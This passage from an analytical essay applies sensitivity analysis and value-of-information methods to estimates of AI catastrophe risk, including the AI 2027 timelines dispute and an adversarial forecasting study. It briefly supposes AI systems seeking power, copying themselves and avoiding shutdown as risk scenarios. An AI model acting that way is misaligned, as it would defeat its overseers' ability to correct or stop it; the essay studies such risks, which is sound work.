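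The simplest way to combine the rows is to average them with equal weights, which gives 7.3%, but the result depends on which rows the analyst listed. Adding a row for three routes that can't happen together, at 15.4%, would raise the average to 8.3%, even though the table already contains two versions of the same idea. A weighted average makes sense if the structures don't overlap and each weight is the probability that its structure is right.

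An analyst who is willing to assign such probabilities can treat the structure as one more input and calculate its share of the variance. Suppose the computer chooses between the original chain and three independent routes at the start of each run, then draws the premises from the illustrative distributions, separately for each route:

```
Var(Y) = average variance within a structure + variance between the structures' means

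equal weights:  45.8 = 23.2 + 22.6  (squared percentage points)
```

The choice of structure accounts for 49% of the variance. Even if the analyst gives the three-route version only a 10% probability, the share is 34%, which is larger than alignment difficulty's 29% share in the original model. The ordinary analysis, which covers only the chain, omits the share due to structure.

Reporting results separately for each model structure avoids the need for weights and shows the reader which assumption produced each number. For expert judgment, EPA's sixth principle lets assessors select alternative plausible scenarios and analyze each one separately. But a reader who needs one probability has to supply the weights, and may give a far-fetched structure as much weight as a likely one. Publishing both the separate results and the weighted average lets readers change the weights they disagree with.

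### The AI 2027 timelines model

A dispute in AI forecasting shows how one structural choice can matter more than the inputs. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. It also published a Monte Carlo model of when AI could become what it called a superhuman coder, a system that can do all the coding work of the best engineers at a leading AI company, much faster and more cheaply.

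The simpler of the model's two methods extends a trend in AI time horizons measured by METR, a research organization. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate (80% in this model). The forecasters started with a 15-minute horizon and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about a 40% probability to steady exponential growth, and 40% to 45% to a "superexponential" curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

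The pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out the equation for that curve. The doubling times form a geometric series:

```
months for n doublings = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

as n grows without limit:  4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months
```

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it started. The next table shows how little the starting point matters for reaching a horizon of ten years, counted as 20,000 working hours. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, set this threshold for a superhuman coder. The figures leave out the model's other adjustments.

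| Starting horizon | Months to target, exponential | Months to target, superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 | 45 |

Making today's AI 60 billion times worse delays the superhuman coder by more than 13 years on the exponential curve, but by only eight months on the superexponential curve. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation with the 15-nanosecond start, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. The output distribution combined two very different forecasts, and its peak came from the superexponential curve.

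An ordinary sensitivity analysis of the inputs would have missed part of this, because the original model kept the 10% reduction per doubling fixed in every run. That number was one of the most influential in the model.

titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's eleven data points. Both fitted closely, so the data were not enough to tell which was right. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months by then. Across six defensible curves, predictions for when the superhuman coder would arrive ranged from mid-2026 to never.

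titotal also found an error in how the simulation calculated the speedup from AI helping with AI research. Run backward, the model implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, while one of its forecasters had estimated a speedup of 3% to 30%. The model's second, preferred method had a different problem. The write-up fitted a curve to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.

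The forecasters paid titotal $500 and later published a full answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). They agreed that many curves fit the data but disagreed that the model was bad. Correcting the speedup error moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the forecasters' own, moved the median under Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

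Lifland defended the superexponential curve and wrote that it deserved more weight than the original 45%. He argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. He also argued that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. These are reasons to expect growth to become faster than exponential at some point. They give much less support to the assumptions that each doubling takes exactly 10% less time than the one before and that this starts immediately, which together put the infinite horizon 45 months away.

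In December 2025 the same group released a replacement, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier one, largely because the group now expects less speedup from AI research assistance before then. The online version lets users switch off some features to see how a simpler model behaves.

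METR has since simplified the new AI Futures model to test it, and reports in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. METR also varied one parameter at a time while drawing the others at random, which avoids tying the result to a single base case. The two parameters that delayed automation the most were how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how slowly automation advances as AI systems improve. The others had modest effects.

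That agreement suggests that the details METR removed matter little, but it is weaker evidence about the assumptions both models share. METR says its main uncertainties are how to measure progress in algorithms and how the computing power behind AI, adjusted for better algorithms, translates into automation of real tasks. If both models are wrong about how computing power translates into automation, they could agree closely on the wrong date.

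## What follows for a decision when one subjective input dominates?

A variance share measures how much an estimate depends on one input, but not whether better knowledge of that input is available or would change what anyone should do. An official deciding whether to clean up a site needs to know both, and so does anyone who wants to base AI policy on a probability of catastrophe.

### EPA's rule for expert judgment

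In its sixth principle, EPA accepts input distributions based on expert judgment and says they can help identify inputs that need more data. But it warns that they reflect the opinions of individuals or groups and "may be subject to considerable bias". Readers may also mistake them for distributions based on hard data unless the assessor documents where they came from. EPA considers it critical to highlight any appreciable effect they have on the outcome when describing the assessment's uncertainty.

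All six of Carlsmith's probabilities are expert judgments, so a general disclaimer about subjectivity would tell readers very little. It would be more useful to name the most influential premises and show how the total changes with other people's answers, as the one-at-a-time test does with his reviewers' answers.

EPA's definition of an expert also fits AI catastrophe poorly. It requires training and experience that give superior knowledge of the subject, access to relevant information, the ability to use it, and recognition by peers. Nobody has experience of AI systems taking power from humanity, so forecasters have to rely on experience in related subjects, such as machine learning.

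In the Superfund guidance, EPA advises assessors to consider both an input's influence and the cost of learning more about it when they decide what data to collect. They should also find out why an influential input varies, since more data can reduce uncertainty but not variability.

Variability can still matter for the decision. In one of EPA's examples, the time people spend in a future park has the strongest effect on the risk estimate, because mountain bikers, hikers and picnickers use the park very differently. More data would not remove those differences, but officials could focus on protecting the people who spend the most time there.

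For estimating alignment difficulty, experiments on whether training removes power-seeking are more promising than surveys of more forecasters, which would only measure their disagreement more precisely.

### What it is worth to learn one input

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) about an input is the average improvement in a decision from learning that input's true value before choosing. Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, recommend it as a measure of sensitivity. With V_a for the payoff from choice a, and X for the input:

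```
EVPI(X) = E_X[ max_a E(V_a | X) ] − max_a E(V_a)
```

The first term is the average payoff, over all possible values of X, when the decision-maker learns X and then makes the best choice for that value. The second term is the payoff from the best choice without learning X. The difference equals the probability that learning X changes the choice, multiplied by the average gain when it does. If the same choice is best for every possible value of X, the EVPI is zero, even if X accounts for nearly all the variance of the output.

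*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) discusses Switzerland's choice among three candidate sites for a nuclear waste repository. One criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. Some factors could change that probability substantially without changing which site was best, for instance by increasing erosion by the same proportion at all three.

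They also work through an invented choice between three protection systems, such as flood barriers, that cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million to build. Adding the expected damage from loads that exceed each system's strength brings the totals to €18.31 million, €15.84 million and €17.12 million, so the second system is best.

| Uncertain input | Probability that learning it changes the choice | EVPI (thousand euros) |
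|---|---|---|
| Strength of system 1 | 0.36 | 459 |
| Typical size of the maximum load | 0.37 | 336 |
| Strength of system 2 | 0.07 | 81 |
| Cost of failure | 0.01 | 2 |
| Strength of system 3 | 0 | 0 |

Learning the strength of system 3 has no value because that system costs €17 million even if it prevents all damage, which is more than the expected total for system 2. Learning the cost of failure is worth only €2,000, even though that cost multiplies the damage under every system and its standard deviation is a third of its mean. The value is low because another system would be the best choice only if the cost of failure were less than about 45% of its mean or more than about 2.8 times its mean.

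The first two rows show why the probability of changing the choice is not enough to measure what learning an input is worth. The probabilities are almost equal, but learning the strength of system 1 is worth over a third more because the average gain from switching is larger. Felli and Hazen (1998) argue in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* that measures based only on the likelihood of a changed decision can greatly overstate sensitivity, since the gain from changing is often small.

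Felli and Hazen's 1999 paper applies the EVPI to a published comparison of treatments for a throat cancer. The best option, surgery followed by radiation, gave an expected 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The original analysts had judged five inputs sensitive, but learning the true value of any one of them would raise that expectation by less than 1.2%. The most valuable input to learn was the probability of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which the analysts had not flagged and which is not among the inputs that Felli and Hazen list as tested. Felli and Hazen assigned the distributions themselves, partly from ranges and comments in the original study, so the exact values are less secure than the general point.

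Variance shares and the EVPI agree in one case, when the decision is to estimate the output and the penalty is the square of the error. Straub and colleagues note that an input's EVPI, divided by the value of learning everything, then equals its first-order index. A variance share therefore suits a forecaster who wants an accurate estimate, but a different input may matter most to someone choosing between a few policies.

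Research rarely reveals an input's exact value, so the EVPI is an upper limit on what a study of that input alone can be worth. A study that costs more than that isn't worth doing for this decision.

### Threshold tests on the six premises

To apply this to the six-premise model, an analyst needs a decision. Suppose a policy would remove a fraction f of the probability of catastrophe, P, and its downsides are as bad as a probability c of catastrophe. The policy is worthwhile if f × P is greater than c, so the threshold for P is c / f. If the policy halves the risk and its downsides are as bad as a 5% chance of catastrophe, the threshold is 10%. If the downsides are a tenth as bad, the threshold is 1%.

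Carlsmith's original estimate of 5.1% supports action if the threshold for acting is 1%, but not if it is 10%. A threshold test calculates how much the probability of one premise would have to change, with the others fixed, to reverse each decision.

| Starting probability | Premises | Product if the premise were certain | Value needed to reach 10% | Value below which the product is under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
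| 40% | 3 and 5 | 12.8% | 78% | 8% |
| 65% | 1 and 4 | 7.9% | impossible | 13% |
| 80% | 2 | 6.4% | impossible | 16% |
| 95% | 6 | 5.4% | impossible | 18% |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment are the only inputs that could each raise the total to 10% on their own, and either would have to rise from 40% to 78%. Two of the eleven reviewers who estimated alignment difficulty put it above 78%, as did three of the eleven who estimated disempowerment.

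Lowering the probability of any one premise can bring the total below 1%, because the total is the product of all six probabilities, but the change has to be large. Lowering a 40% premise enough would take evidence about eight times as likely if the premise is false as if it is true. For the 95% premise, the evidence would have to be about 84 times as likely. For every premise except incentives, at least one reviewer gave an answer low enough to reverse the choice, though the only such answer on premise 6 came from Anonymous 2, who may have misread the premise.

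The test shows which changes would matter, but the analyst needs the input distributions to tell how probable those changes are. The next table assumes a policy that removes the whole risk. It gives the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), in percentage points of catastrophe risk, for learning where the forecaster's probability for alignment difficulty would settle. The narrow distribution is the illustrative one with alpha + beta = 9, and the wide one has alpha + beta = 1.

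| Threshold for action | Choice changes, narrow | EVPI, narrow | Choice changes, wide | EVPI, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% of draws | 0.001 | 28% of draws | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.8% of draws | 0.004 | 22% of draws | 0.37 |
| 15% | never | 0 | never | 0 |

Alignment difficulty accounts for 29% of the variance with the narrow distribution and 58% with the wide one, whatever the threshold. The value to the decision of learning how difficult alignment is ranges from zero to more than a third of a percentage point. At a threshold of 10%, widening the distribution doubles the variance share but makes this information roughly a hundred times more valuable. At 15%, the information has no value, even though alignment difficulty dominates the variance, because the total can't exceed 12.8% however difficult alignment is.

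A premise that cannot change the choice alone can still change it in combination with others. At the 10% threshold, neither timelines nor high-impact failures can change the choice alone, but if both were certain, the total would be 12.2%. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment would each need to rise only to 56% to reach the threshold together, which is quite possible if the same discovery about AI systems affects both. Changing the model's structure to three routes that share the first three premises also raises the total above the threshold, to 11.9%, without changing any of Carlsmith's probabilities.

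The threshold is partly a value judgment, because people disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be and how much a policy costs. *Big bang, low bar* criticizes a *Nature* editorial for dismissing scientists' concerns about catastrophic AI as fearmongering, and argues that the bar for taking them seriously should be low. That supports a low threshold for cheap measures such as further study, but a costly or irreversible policy could reasonably have a much higher one.

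### Can evidence narrow the dominant judgments?

Information has value only if somebody can obtain it. The most direct evidence of whether people can comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which describes an attempt to find out what would change people's minds. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 specialists who were concerned about AI catastrophe and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

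The study looked for cruxes, which are questions about the near future whose answers should change someone's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and their estimate of the catastrophe risk if it was yes and if it was no. Most of the questions resolve by 2030.

The discussion changed the estimates little. The median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics and fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the attention that policymakers and the public gave AI risk after the release of GPT-4, a point the skeptics had not made.

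One of the best questions was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Questions about economic effects and many measures of AI progress were weaker cruxes.

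A 5% reduction is small, but the same question could still matter for a decision. The Forecasting Research Institute gives two examples to show what a fairly informative question looks like:

| Participant | Estimate now | If the answer is yes (20% chance) | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Skeptical | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

At a threshold of 10%, the first question could change the concerned person's choice, but the second could not change the skeptic's. At 2%, the reverse is true. In practice, the two groups also found different questions most informative. Concerned participants mostly wanted to know about alignment research, while skeptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems actually seeking power. A study designed to settle one group's doubts might therefore do little to settle the other's.

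The project also suggests which of Carlsmith's premises people disagree about. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for skeptics, 88% for the concerned). They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The last three roughly correspond to premises 3 to 5. The match is imperfect because the institute counted only extinction or unrecoverable collapse as a catastrophe, which would exclude some cases of permanent disempowerment.

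These results come from 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, and the forecasts are more than three years old. Participants changed their views slowly, which shows that discussion was not enough to settle the disagreement but is weaker evidence about what experiments could do. Skeptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive and said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute also points out that if one question could remove most of a disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. Its *adversarial-collab* repository contains the code and participants' forecasts, which are a starting point for finding better questions.

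In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report a similar result from an earlier tournament, in which four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. AI risk may not be unusual in this respect. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers researchers who had worked with their scientific opponents on other subjects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

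Evidence may also be unable to settle some disagreements. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises of the AI risk debate into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. An experiment could provide evidence on a factual or causal premise, such as whether a training method removes power-seeking. It could help much less with premise 6, where people disagree partly about what would make a future under AI control bad. If that premise dominated someone's estimate, more laboratory work would be a poor way to reduce the spread.

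### Does dominance disqualify the total?

One view is that an estimate that depends mainly on one guess should not guide policy, because multiplying the guess by five other numbers makes it look more rigorous than it is, and anyone can get the answer they want by adjusting the dominant input. The skeptics in the institute's project went further and tended to doubt that multi-step arguments were useful for forecasting at all.

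The opposing view is that finding the dominant input is the main benefit of the exercise. A forecaster who only states 5% may be relying on the same guess about alignment difficulty, but nobody can see or challenge it. Heckerman and Jimison offer some support from decision theory in *A Bayesian Perspective on Confidence*, where they argue that a person's lack of confidence in a probability is a sign that modeling it further may improve the decision, and that this benefit has to justify the extra work.

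A government should not let a policy depend on whether the total is 5.1% or 4.9%, when the reviewers' answers on one premise can move that total by several points. But rejecting the total doesn't remove the guess from the decision, because a government that does nothing is also acting on a view about the risk, usually an unstated one.

How serious the problem is depends on the level of risk at which a policy becomes worthwhile. With the reviewers' third-lowest and third-highest answers on alignment difficulty, the total stays between 3.9% and 9.6%. Disagreement within that range doesn't change the decision on a policy with a threshold of 1% or 15%. It can change the decision when the threshold is 5%, and the argument should then be about alignment difficulty itself, because the total only reflects whichever answer was entered. One skeptic in the institute's project thought the policy response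 should be the same for a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. For someone with that view, even the gap between the two groups may matter less than it appears.

The second view also needs a qualification, because breaking an estimate into steps exposes only the judgments that appear as steps. Readers who see a detailed ranking may be less inclined to look for doubtful assumptions in the estimate's structure or for premises fixed at a single value.

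Neither view implies that a decision-maker should wait until someone resolves the uncertainty about the dominant input. Until new evidence arrives, the best choice is the one the current average estimate supports, unless waiting has enough value. Waiting makes most sense when a policy is hard to reverse, useful evidence is likely soon, and the risk during the delay is small. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years has less reason to wait than someone who expects them in fifty, even if both are equally unsure about alignment.
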